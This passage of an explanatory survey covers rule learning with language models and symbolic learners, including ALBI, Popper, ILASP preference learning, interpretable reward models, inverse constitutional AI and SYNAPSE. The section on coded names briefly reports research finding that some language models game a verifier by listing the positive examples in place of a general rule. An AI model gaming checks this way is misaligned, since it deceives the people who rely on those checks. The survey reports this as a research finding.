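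The formula also shows why ALBI needs clean labels. If the passenger had marked one good spot as bad by mistake, the correct rule would score 0.47, while a rule that accepts a single positive example and nothing else would score 112.

The tests used 30 standard tasks without errors in the data, and three models from 2026. Popper and all three versions of ALBI solved every task:

| System | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with coded names |
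|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 seconds | – |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 seconds | 2.6 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 seconds | 2.5 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds | 1.9 |

The model needed fewer rounds, but each one took far longer, so Popper was four to 20 times faster on average. The model helps more where the symbolic search struggles. On the task that took Popper almost 20 minutes, every version of ALBI found a rule in one or two rounds.

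The two systems also searched different spaces. Popper was helped by limits on the number of conditions and variables, which ALBI did not receive. But ALBI could use parts of Prolog that were not on the list of allowed predicates. In a Zendo task, it used "is not equal to" to write a two-rule solution in four rounds. Popper, which did not have this condition, took 26 rounds.

### What the coded names rule out

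A model might solve a task about `parent` and `grandparent` by knowing what the words mean rather than learning from the examples. To check this, Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a code such as `p1`. ALBI needed more rounds but still solved all 30 tasks, so its success did not depend on the names.

However, some solutions became more complicated. The solution to the Zendo task grew from two rules to seven, and the solution to a game-playing task grew from 8 literals to 18. ALBI counts a task as solved if the rules fit all the given examples, so these longer solutions count as full successes even if they would do worse on new data. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models even list the positive examples instead of giving a general rule, which passes the same kind of test.

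The codes also don't rule out that the model memorised the tasks. All 30 come from Popper's public collection, and a model could recognise a problem from its structure or examples. The experiment doesn't involve images, from which some facts would be read incorrectly.

Fresh tasks give a less flattering picture. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, generate new puzzles about trains and ask for the shortest rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Each model had one attempt per puzzle:

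| Model | Easiest puzzles | Hardest puzzles | Cost of 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 46% | $103 |
| o3 | 99% | 45% | $207 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | $20 |

These models are older than those in ALBI and received no feedback, so the gap doesn't show how much of ALBI's success came from familiar tasks. Testing ALBI on new puzzles would show this. The improvement from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5, released in 2025, suggests that the models of late 2026 would do considerably better.

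### Do models find the simplest rule?

Many rules can fit a few examples, and learners such as Popper are designed to choose a short one. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether language models do the same. The model reads a description of an invented world with some facts missing, and has to propose facts that explain a set of observations. An answer has "weak accuracy" if it explains all the observations, and "strong accuracy" if it is also the simplest explanation.

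For example, suppose we observe that several rats and squirrels are mammals, and the model already contains the fact that rats and squirrels are rodents. The simplest explanation is that all rodents are mammals. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain the same observations, but that takes two statements, and neither covers beavers.

Sun and Saparov also measure how much work each proposed statement does:

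quality = average uses per proposed statement / average uses per statement in the simplest answer

In one of their examples, the simplest answer has three statements, and the explanations use each one three times, for an average of 3. A longer answer has five statements, used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67. An answer that fails to explain something scores 0.

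When one fact was missing from a simple world, every model in the main test was right more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts and one more level in the hierarchy, all but GPT-4o fell below 50%. The newer models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better. They often explained almost everything in the simpler worlds, but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Some answers just repeated an observation, and others reversed a relation, claiming for instance that all mammals are cats.

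ALBI tries to correct for this by asking the model three times to shorten a successful solution, with Prolog checking each attempt. GPT 5.4 Pro shortened all 12 of the solutions where this applied and removed 87 literals in total. Some of the saving was only a change of notation, as in this pair:

`f(A) :- head(A, B), even(B), tail(A, C), f(C).`
`f([A|B]) :- even(A), f(B).`

Both rules require the first element of a list to be even and the rest of the list to satisfy f. The second has fewer literals because Prolog's list notation, `[A|B]`, replaces `head` and `tail`. It is easier to read only for someone who knows the notation.

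In the program-analysis task without negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into a wrong one that still passed every test. If a passenger labels only good spots, the drop-off rule can lose all its conditions in the same way, since a rule that accepts everything also accepts every good spot. Prolog can't detect the mistake unless at least one example contradicts the shorter rule.

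### Why keep a symbolic learner?

The search is still needed if a model's first proposal is usually right. In ALBI, 40% of tasks needed more than one round even with meaningful names, and nobody would have known which ones without a test. Testing proposals with a program also works better than relying on the model's own evaluation, as Yu and colleagues found when they had language models invent predicates.

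Any program that can run a rule can test it, so testing alone doesn't justify using a full symbolic learner. The learner's advantage is that it can search a whole space of rules. A language model that fails 20 times may have missed a rule that fits. If Popper searches its whole space and finds nothing, no rule in that space fits the examples, and the user knows to add a predicate, allow longer rules or check the labels. Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that ALBI gives up this guarantee.

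A symbolic learner can also prove that no shorter rule fits, and a good proposal makes this much cheaper. Suppose a model proposes the three-condition drop-off rule, which has four literals including the head, and it fits all the labelled spots. With ten predicates and negation, only 201 bodies have fewer than three conditions:

1 + (10 × 2) + (45 × 4) = 201

Pairs of rules need no separate tests, because any pair with fewer than four literals in total would include a rule without conditions, which accepts every spot. A program can therefore prove that the proposal is as short as possible by testing 201 candidates. If the model had chosen four predicates in advance, the same kind of proof would not rule out shorter rules that use the six it dropped. It is safer to let the model propose a rule freely and then check for shorter ones across the full vocabulary.

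The program could also look for ties among rules of the same length. Another 960 single rules and 190 pairs of one-condition rules have exactly four literals. If several of them fit, the labels don't determine which one the passenger has in mind, however confident the model is in its proposal. Labeling a new photograph on which the tied rules disagree would eliminate some of them.

Popper or a similar program can run these checks in a fraction of a second on a task this small, but they need much more computation as rules get longer. With 20 predicates, a proposal with six conditions leaves about 584,000 shorter single rules to test, and checking pairs of rules is no longer trivial. The proof also assumes the symbols are correct, so if the perception network misses an obstruction, neither the proof nor a better proposal from the model can make up for it.

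## How can a preference be written and learned as a rule?

The drop-off rule sorts spots into good and not good. The taxi can't use it to choose between two spots that pass, or to find the least bad spot when none passes. Adding more grades, such as "excellent" and "poor", solves only part of the problem. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) points out that a system that learns ratings may rate many options as good even when some are better than others. A preference has to rank the options and often has to weigh one feature against another, such as a longer walk against more shade.

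### Penalties and priority levels

In answer set programming, weak constraints can express such a ranking. Suppose a diner dislikes dairy and difficult recipes but likes vegetables:

`:~ dairy(V). [V@1, dairy]`
`:~ difficulty(V). [V@1, difficulty]`
`:~ vegetables(V). [-V@1, vegetables]`

The first line gives a dish with an amount V of dairy a penalty of V at priority level 1. The minus sign in the third line turns the penalty into a reward. The word at the end of each bracket is a label. ASP counts identical brackets only once, so without the labels, a dish with 2 units of dairy and a difficulty of 2 would get a total penalty of 2 instead of 4.

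Here are the totals for two dishes with invented values:

| Dish | Dairy | Difficulty | Vegetables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| Ratatouille | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 + 4 − 5 = −1 |

Ratatouille has the lower total, so the diner prefers it. If the diner has very little time to cook, we can change the second constraint to `[V@2, difficulty]`. ASP compares the totals at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. At level 2, lasagne's total is 2 and ratatouille's is 4, so the diner now prefers lasagne, whatever the quantity of vegetables.

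When all constraints have the same priority level and each has a single condition, the result is a weighted sum, like the last step of a concept bottleneck model. With several priority levels, a lower level matters only when the higher levels are tied. A constraint can also have several conditions, so dairy could count against a dish only if the dish is a first course.

### Learning from ordered pairs

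Positive and negative examples cannot teach a weak constraint. They show which answer sets a program should have, and a weak constraint only changes the order among them. A learner that favours short programs would therefore always leave it out. ILASP solves this with a further type of example:

`#brave_ordering(ratatouille, lasagne, <).`

This means ratatouille should have the lower total. Other operators can express, for instance, that a person likes two dishes equally. ILASP then minimises length plus penalties as usual, with a penalty for each pair it misses.

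A dish that is only partly described can have several answer sets. A "brave" ordering requires at least one pair of answer sets to be in the right order, while a "cautious" ordering requires every pair to be. For fully described dishes, the two are the same.

From the pair above, ILASP could conclude that the diner wants less dairy, more vegetables or more difficult recipes, since each of these explains the pair with only one condition. Suppose the diner also prefers an omelette (dairy 1, difficulty 1, vegetables 0) to lasagne. Only "less dairy" fits both pairs, so ILASP would return it, even though the diner also cares about difficulty and vegetables. It would add another constraint only after seeing enough pairs that dairy alone can't explain.

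Weak constraints cannot reproduce every set of preferences. If someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no assignment of totals fits all three choices, so the rules ILASP learns must get at least one wrong.

Law and colleagues give an example in which ILASP learns how a traveller chooses between journeys. The traveller's first priority is to avoid walking through areas with a high crime rate, the second is to take fewer buses, and the third is to walk a shorter total distance.

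### Early results

In the 2015 paper, Law and colleagues tested ILASP on preferences about interview timetables. Each hidden preference consisted of one to three constraints from a list of 184. After learning from about ten random pairs of timetables, ILASP could predict the order of two timetables 90% of the time.

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, added wrong labels. On simulated journeys, accuracy stayed above 90% when 20% of the pairs had the wrong label, and was just under 80% when 40% did. They also used two surveys in which people ranked ten cars or ten kinds of sushi:

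| Method | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP | 88% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 83% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 75% | 81% |
| Aleph | 73% | 78% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods predict new preferences, because the training pairs often imply the test pairs. If a person prefers a to b and b to c, we can infer that they prefer a to c. Law and colleagues therefore repeated the car test and held back every pair that involved one of the cars. ILASP still scored 86%, but they did not report how the other methods did on this harder test.

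For one person, ILASP learned four preferences about cars. From most to least important, they were hybrids over other cars, automatic sedans, smaller engines, and sedans over SUVs.

### Explaining a network's model of someone's taste

ILASP can also learn from pairs that a neural network has labelled, which gives a readable approximation of the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 100 recipes with the most votes on GialloZafferano, an Italian cookery website. Each recipe had a category, cost, difficulty, preparation time, and scores for its ingredients and cooking methods.

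Fifty-four people each ranked 21 of the recipes in three overlapping lists, which gave 210 pairs per person. The researchers labelled a pair "uncertain" if the lists did not settle its order, which happened for about 17% of pairs. They trained a separate network for each person on 157 pairs, and the networks correctly predicted about 83% of the remaining pairs on average. The ILASP results cover only the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

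For a global approximation, which describes the whole network, the researchers drew new pairs of recipes at random and had the network label them. ILASP learned from 45, 105 or 190 of these pairs. Fidelity is the share of 105 other pairs on which the learned theory agreed with the network.

Run time was the main difficulty, because ILASP lists every possible constraint before choosing any. To shorten the list, Fossemò and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a large set of features with a few weighted mixtures, called components, that preserve most of the variation. Their "indirect" method gives ILASP only the original features with the largest weights in the main components, while their "direct" method gives it the components themselves.

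| Input to ILASP | Training pairs | Fidelity | Run time | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 45 | 66.6% | 72 seconds | 3.5 |
| All features | 105 | 71.6% | 1 hour 42 minutes | 5.0 |
| All features | 190 | 65.0% | 6 hours 10 minutes | 5.0 |
| 15 selected features | 45 | 68.2% | 64 seconds | 3.8 |
| 15 selected features | 105 | 73.7% | 16 minutes | 4.9 |
| 15 selected features | 190 | 65.8% | 1 hour 53 minutes | 5.0 |
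| 10 components | 45 | 70.2% | 5 seconds | 1.6 |
| 10 components | 105 | 72.4% | 13 seconds | 1.6 |
| 10 components | 190 | 69.3% | 25 seconds | 1.8 |

PCA cut running time by hours without lowering fidelity, and its components gave the fastest runs and the shortest theories. But people can't directly interpret a constraint about "component 3", so the researchers translated each component back into the few features with the largest weights. The explanation people read therefore only approximates the theory that ILASP learned. Fidelity was lower with 190 pairs than with 105, which the researchers attribute to the 190 pairs happening to be less like the pairs used to train the networks.

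The theory also reproduced some labels poorly, despite a fidelity of about 70%. Precision and recall, which measure performance on individual labels, were mostly between 35% and 50%. Fossemò and colleagues link this to the small share of "uncertain" pairs.

They also checked the theories against each person's own ratings of ingredients and cooking methods, on a scale from 1 to 10. For each theory, they kept the features but replaced the penalties and levels with ones based on these ratings. With 105 training pairs, the original and modified theories made the same choice for 61% of pairs when ILASP used selected features, and 57% when it used ten components. This test can show whether a theory treats a feature as the person does, but not whether ILASP picked the features that matter most.

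ILASP did better when it learned from people's own answers instead of the network's. With selected features, it predicted 77.5% of held-back answers correctly, though it took 43 hours. With 20 components, it reached 72.4% in about a minute. The networks averaged 83%, but that figure is not strictly comparable because it isn't limited to the same ten people. Still, someone who has the original answers may do better to learn the rule directly from them, without the network.

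### Explaining one choice at a time

A local approximation explains a single prediction. Fossemò and colleagues added random noise to the features of the two recipes, had the network label the altered pairs, and gave these to ILASP. They then checked whether the learned theory agreed with the network on the original pair. With 105 altered pairs and selected features, the results depended heavily on the amount of noise:

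| Noise (standard deviation) | Fidelity | Run time per explanation | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 16 minutes | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 4 seconds | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 4 seconds | 1.0 |

The results in the last two rows are less impressive than they look. When the altered recipes are almost identical to the originals, the network gives nearly all of them the same label, so a single constraint in the right direction is enough to get these results.

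The figures also exclude the 5–10% of cases in which ILASP returned no constraints. This happened when the network had labelled nearly every altered pair "uncertain". An empty theory gives both recipes the same total, so it was arguably correct in these cases.

Producing many local explanations is also slow. With 190 altered pairs per choice and a noise level of 0.1, explaining 105 choices would take almost 12 hours, while learning one global theory took less than two.

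### Reading a learned theory

Fossemò and colleagues give this example of a global theory:

`:~ value(dairies, V1), category(3). [V1@5, V1]`
`:~ value(stewing, V1). [V1@4, V1]`
`:~ value(difficulty, V1). [-V1@3, V1]`
`:~ value(meat, V1). [-V1@2, V1]`
`:~ value(vegetables, V1). [-V1@1, V1]`

Category 3 means first courses. The person's top priority is avoiding dairy in first courses. After that, they prefer less stewing, then more difficult recipes, then more meat, then more vegetables.

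The summary "avoid dairy in first courses" is easy to misunderstand. The dairy penalty applies only to first courses, so under this theory every main course ranks above every first course that contains any dairy. Few readers would expect the summary to mean that the person prefers a very cheesy main course to pasta with a little butter.

One passage in the recipe paper says that level 1 comes first, which would make vegetables the top priority. But the rest of the paper and ILASP's own papers put the highest level first.

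### Would this work with images?

ILASP received the recipes as ready-made features, and Fossemò and colleagues leave images to future work. No published system appears to learn weak constraints from concepts a network detects in images. FFNSL and NSIL connect ILASP to images, but in the experiments described earlier they learned other kinds of rules.

Perception errors would affect an ordered pair of photographs more often than a single photograph, because the network has to read both correctly. A system could lower the penalty for pairs that the network reads with low confidence, as FFNSL does with single examples.

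### Scoring named concepts

Language model developers also have to learn preferences from pairs. They often train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. An ordinary reward model gives a score without a reason.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, split the score into ten named concepts, including correctness, safety, verbosity and readability. One network scores an answer on each concept, and another reads the prompt and decides how much each concept should count:

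reward = the sum of weight × concept score
probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for readability, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 2 and readability a weight of 1 for a casual question, the rewards are 2.0 for A and 2.1 for B, and the model slightly prefers B. If the weight of correctness rises to 4 for a medical question, the rewards become 3.8 and 3.3, and the model prefers A with a probability of 62%.

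The model can express degrees of preference, and its priorities can change with the context. It has no strict priority levels, so a large enough advantage in readability can outweigh an error. A user can read the weights for any one prompt, but the network that produces them is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

Laguna and colleagues measured accuracy on both preferences and concepts. To avoid labelling all ten concepts for every pair, their system requests the labels estimated to be most informative. This improved concept accuracy faster than random requests did, but preference accuracy stayed about the same. As with reasoning shortcuts, accurate predictions of the final choice do not guarantee accurate concepts. The concept labels also came from GPT-4o, so a high accuracy score for "honesty" means that the model's predictions match GPT-4o's labels.

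### Writing preferences as principles

A list of principles in plain language needs no fixed set of concepts. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by such a list, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction and infer the list from people's choices:

1. For each pair of answers, a language model proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
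2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies every remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best.

The researchers tested a constitution by giving it to a language model and counting how many held-back choices the model predicted. A model that already shares people's tastes could predict these choices without the constitution, so they also reversed all the labels in the AlpacaEval dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one learned from 65 pairs. On the original labels, the constitution did not improve agreement.

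The method can find preferences that nobody specified in advance. For example, a principle that favours numbered lists matched 73% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove people chose answers because of the lists. Several constitutions may also fit the same data equally well.

They also wrote constitutions for two individuals, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. Each constitution helped the model predict the choices of the person it was written for, but not the other person's. But with so few choices, the researchers had to test each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it.

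### Who decides when principles conflict?

A constitution might favour both brevity and detail without explaining which matters more. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured the effect of this gap on three datasets. They gave the same principles to a language model, which made an overall judgement, and to a program that took a majority vote of the principles. The two agreed on only 73% of pairs. The language model predicted 64.5% of people's choices and the majority vote predicted 60.7%, so some of the model's success probably came from its own judgement rather than the principles.

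Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting doubtful ones using examples where they failed. Agreement rose to 78%, and the majority vote almost caught up, at 64.6% against 65.5%. The wording was still ambiguous. When two language models both rated a principle as relevant, their votes matched about 73% of the time, while a single model's votes matched about 80% of the time when it was asked again.

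| Form of preference | What it can express | What applies it | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak constraints | penalties, strict priorities and combinations of conditions | an ASP solver | held-back pairs, or agreement with a network |
| Concept-based reward model | a weighted sum whose weights depend on the prompt | trained networks | accuracy on preferences and on concepts |
| Plain-language principles | almost anything, but usually not how to settle conflicts | a language model, sometimes with a program that counts votes | held-back choices, and agreement between ways of applying them |

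Weak constraints could supply the rule that a constitution lacks for combining its principles. Each principle would become a constraint that penalises choosing the answer it votes against. If all the constraints had the same penalty and priority level, they would reproduce the majority vote. Putting each on a separate level would mean following the most important principle that applies, a method that predicted 62.5% of choices with the improved principles. A user could then see and change the combining rule, but a language model would still have to interpret each principle for a particular answer.

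## Can one person's visual preference be learned from a few demonstrations?

The diners in the recipe study ranked dishes that already came with lists of features, but a taxi passenger sees only the street, and few passengers would label more than a few dozen spots. Modak and colleagues built SYNAPSE for this situation. It learns more from each example by having the user drive a robot with a joystick to a spot they like and explain the choice in a sentence. SYNAPSE takes the structure of the rule from the sentence and the numbers in it from the drive.

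*Iterative Program Synthesis for Adaptable Social Navigation* (Holtz, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system from the same laboratory that had no such explanations. The system used demonstrations to learn readable programs for moving among people, and extended a program when a new situation didn't fit it.

### From a sentence to a sketch

Suppose the user says that a spot is good because it is on the sidewalk, far from a person and a car, and not in the way. SYNAPSE then works as follows:

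1. A language model, GPT-4, extracts the entities (sidewalk, person, car) and the predicates (on, far, in the way). Vision models find the entities in the image.
2. If the system has no definition of a predicate, it asks the user for one. It learns the new predicate by the same procedure and keeps it for later use.
3. GPT-4 translates the sentence into a logical formula with a verdict, here "good". It then edits the existing program to return this verdict whenever the formula holds.
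4. A solver fills in the numbers.

Step 3 produces a program sketch, which has a fixed structure but leaves its numbers blank. The blanks are called holes:

`if on(sidewalk) and distance(person) > ?1 and distance(car) > ?2 and not in_way: good`
`else: bad`

The holes are there because "far" depends on the person. The finished program evaluates every location in an image and outputs a map of good and bad areas.

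### Filling in the holes

Take a simpler sketch with one hole, in which a spot is good if its distance from a door is at most t. The user has shown good spots 3.1, 4.6 and 5.0 metres from a door and bad ones at 7.2 and 9.0. SYNAPSE measures these distances in the images, which leaves five conditions on t:

3.1 ≤ t, 4.6 ≤ t, 5.0 ≤ t, t < 7.2, t < 9.0

Any threshold from 5.0 up to 7.2 (but not 7.2 itself) fits. Without the bad spots, t could be a kilometre.

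Now the user adds a good spot at 8.0 metres. This requires t to be at least 8.0, which contradicts t < 7.2, so no threshold fits all six examples. SYNAPSE therefore uses a maximum satisfiability solver, which looks for the value that meets as many of the conditions as possible:

| Threshold | Examples it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 5.0 up to 7.2 | the good spot at 8.0 |
| 7.2 up to 8.0 | the bad spot at 7.2 and the good spot at 8.0 |
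| 8.0 up to 9.0 | the bad spot at 7.2 |

The first and last ranges tie with one mistake each, so the solver could return either. The choice matters for a new spot at 7.5 metres, which a threshold of 6 rejects and a threshold of 8.5 accepts. But the finished program contains only one number, so someone reading it can't tell that the evidence was evenly split.

The conflict may come from a mistake by the user or from a wrong distance, since a neural network estimates depth from a single photograph. If the last spot was actually 7.0 metres away, a threshold between 7.0 and 7.2 would fit every demonstration. Or the user may have accepted a longer walk because the spot was shaded. In that case the sketch lacks a condition for shade, and the solver can't add one because it only changes numbers.

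Using probabilities would at least preserve the tie. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, which uses a language model to write many programs that could explain someone's behaviour. If a program predicts an observed action, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, and divides ε among the other possible actions. With two verdicts and ε = 0.1, a threshold in either tied range would score 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059, while one in the middle range would score 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0066. If the two tied ranges are initially equally likely, the system would be about 50% sure of its verdict on a spot at 7.5 metres. It could then break the tie by asking the user about that spot.

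*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) presents an algorithm that asks about the input whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about the program. Before the spot at 8.0 metres arrived, we could have divided the threshold's possible range, from 5.0 to 7.2 metres, into eight equally likely bands of 27.5 centimetres. Asking about a spot at 6.1 metres would rule out half of them, and two more such questions would identify the band. On a set of programming tasks, the algorithm improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone. But it assumes that every answer is correct, so one mistaken answer from a passenger would permanently rule out the right threshold.

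Users can also answer more general questions. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) presents multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave. In this case, one question might be whether an eight-metre walk is ever acceptable.

### Tests on a university campus

Modak and colleagues labelled 815 images of the University of Texas campus for three tasks: where a robot should pull over in an emergency, where a taxi should drop off a passenger, and where a car should park. They used the images from one part of the campus only for testing. For the emergency task, SYNAPSE learned from 29 demonstrations, while the neural baselines learned from 224 labelled images.

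The score measures overlap. For the good areas, it divides the area that both the program and the label mark as good by the area that either marks as good. It does the same for the rest of the image, then averages the two results. These are the scores in the new area, as percentages:

| Method | Emergency stop | Drop-off | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNAPSE | 74.1 | 80.7 | 62.8 |
| NS-CL, an earlier neuro-symbolic learner | 63.7 | 64.0 | 45.2 |
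| DinoV2, an image network | 51.2 | 59.1 | 52.8 |
| SegFormer, an image network given depth | 56.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| VisProg, which writes programs that call vision models | 41.8 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 33.9 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

SYNAPSE did best on all three tasks, though by less than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the closest baseline's score on the emergency task as 57.4, but NS-CL scored 63.7, so SYNAPSE led by about 10 points instead of 17. On parking, a smaller version of DinoV2 scored 57.3, which reduces the lead to about 5 points.

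SYNAPSE's main advantage is that its programs still work in a new place. On parking, SegFormer almost matched it in the familiar part of the campus, scoring 65.7 to SYNAPSE's 66.9, but fell to 50.0 in the new area. A threshold on the distance to a door doesn't depend on what the buildings look like, as long as the detector can still find the door.

The averages also make every method look better than it is, because most of each image is background. If the good area covers 3% of an image, a program that marks nothing as good scores 0 on that area and 97 on the rest, for an average of 48.5. On the good areas alone, the results in the new area were:

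| | Emergency stop | Drop-off | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNAPSE | 50.2 | 63.1 | 27.2 |
| Best baseline | 30.2 | 34.3 | 22.4 |

An overlap of 27.2% is low. If the program and the label mark areas of equal size, only 43% of the area the program marks as good for parking is good. The drop-off program is much better, at 77% by the same calculation.

The comparison between 29 demonstrations and 224 images also leaves out some work. Each demonstration includes a drive and an explanation, so it contains more information than a labelled image. The researchers had to train a separate model to recognise terrain, because general vision models recognised it poorly. They also tuned the object detector's settings for each kind of object.

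### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of the system matter, Modak and colleagues changed them one at a time and measured overlap on all the emergency images:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.1 |
| With either of two other object detectors | 70.2–73.4 |
| With any of three other language models | 63.6–71.6 |
| Edits the sketch in one step, using predicates the full system had learned | 68.9 |
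| Guesses what unknown predicates mean instead of asking | 64.1 |
| Edits the sketch in one step, using only basic predicates | 60.7 |
| DinoV2, trained on 29 images | 65.7 |

Performance fell by 12 points when SYNAPSE inferred a predicate's meaning from its name instead of asking the user. In these experiments, users gave only a verbal explanation of each new predicate, with no further demonstrations, so a sentence about what counts as "in the way" was evidently enough to help.

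Writing the logical formula before editing the sketch also helped. Even with all the learned predicates available, GPT-4 did 7 points worse when it had to edit the program directly. In another test, the order of the demonstrations made little difference after about 12.

### Do the programs fit their owners?

Ten people tested SYNAPSE on a different preference, how to arrange objects on a dinner table. For five of the eight sets of objects, each person showed SYNAPSE one arrangement and explained it. The participants then rated the learned programs' arrangements from 1 to 10. SYNAPSE averaged 7.0 over all eight sets, compared with 4.2 for LLM-GROP, which relies on a language model's common sense about where things go.

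Each participant also rated arrangements from the other nine people's programs. All ten gave their highest average rating to the program learned from their own demonstrations. This result would be extremely unlikely if the programs had captured only what everyone likes. However, the averages include the five sets that participants had arranged, so some may have favoured a layout because they recognised it. The ratings for the three new sets alone would be better evidence.

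In a similar test on the emergency task, the researchers ran each user's program on images labelled by the other users. The programs generally matched their own user's labels best.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

SYNAPSE can use only the conditions that appear in the user's explanations. Suppose a passenger says "close to the door" but is actually choosing spots for their shade. If the chosen spots, at 3.1, 4.6 and 5.0 metres from the door, are all shaded, and the rejected ones, at 7.2 and 9.0 metres, are in the sun, a distance threshold fits every example and the solver reports no conflict. The taxi will then stop at a sunny spot by a door rather than a shaded one 12 metres away.

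A learner such as Popper, searching the full vocabulary without the explanation, would find that "shaded" fits the same five spots. The passenger could then judge a spot where the two rules give different answers. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) works without explanations, inferring spatial formulas such as "every apple is east of every can" from how people place objects. But some formulas will fit a few examples by accident, and an explanation would exclude most of them. So neither demonstrations nor explanations are safe to rely on alone.

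We don't know how often people give the wrong reason for this kind of choice, because many experiments avoid the problem. The campus labels mark the places that match the user's intended preference, so these labels may follow the stated rule more closely than spontaneous choices would. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people typed corrections to a robot, but the researchers had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the participants knew the right reason in advance. The table-setting study is more informative because people rated the results by their own taste.

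A real person can also have several reasons for one choice. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) asked 63 people about four reasons for where they put household objects: practicality, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. The answers were moderately correlated, so someone who mentions only habit may also have been thinking about practicality.

### Later systems

The closest later system is *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), which lets people teach a car to drive in a racing game. As in SYNAPSE, a language model turns a user's instructions into the structure of a program, and demonstrations determine the numbers. InterPReT then shows the user a plain-English summary of the program. One user took the variable name "border" from a summary and asked for full speed when it was below 0.4. The next version of the program contained exactly that condition.

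Zhu and colleagues compared InterPReT with an ordinary neural network in a study with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half taught one system and half the other. The two systems performed equally well on the training track, with average speed scores around 50, but InterPReT needed 44% less demonstration data. On new tracks, its average speed score was about 8 points higher than the neural network's. Programs that the language model had structured without the users' instructions did worse in every condition, so the instructions helped beyond giving the program a structure.

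This is better evidence about teaching than about personal taste, because everyone had the same goal of finishing quickly. InterPReT also received the car's speed and the track's position as ready-made numbers, so it didn't have to handle perception errors. Because it learns all its numerical values from the demonstrations, a user who says "go fast" but drives slowly teaches it to treat a slow speed as fast.

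ROTE doesn't need people to explain their actions, because its language model proposes programs from the actions themselves. In a simple grid world, it predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. However, the participants were following assigned routines, and ROTE predicts actions rather than preferences among options someone hasn't tried.

SYNAPSE does not account for preferences that change. It gives the first demonstration as much weight as the last, and Modak and colleagues suggest giving recent ones more. In the door example, doubling the weight of the latest spot, at 8.0 metres, would break the tie in favour of a threshold between 8.0 and 9.0. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), the user states the change instead. The robot keeps a list of plain-language rules, each tied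 to conditions such as room type or lighting, and a language model updates the list when the user comments. This makes a change of mind easy to record, but another language model decides how strongly each rule affects the robot's movement, so the system never measures what the user means by "close".

None of these systems was evaluated on SYNAPSE's campus test, so they can't be ranked directly against it. SYNAPSE appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, but the models it used and was compared with date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison with GPT-4 is especially dated. Modak and colleagues described the learned program to GPT-4 in words, and it still marked the wrong areas, so GPT-4's main weakness was probably locating things in the image. Newer models are likely to do this much better, which would also help SYNAPSE's own perception.

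## What can be checked once the rule is written down?

A taxi company that has learned the drop-off rule may want to know whether its staff understand the rule, whether the rule ever accepts a blocked spot, and whether a taxi ever stops at one. An experiment can test whether the staff understand the rule, and a solver can check the rule against every possible combination of symbols. Neither shows whether a taxi will stop at a blocked spot, because that also depends on the perception network.

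### Can people use a learned rule?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie set out three standards for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also writes down, in symbols, what it has learned, as Popper and ILASP do. An ultra-strong learner teaches its result to people, who then do better than they would studying the same data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for science should aim for the ultra-strong standard, which researchers can test by checking whether people use the result correctly.

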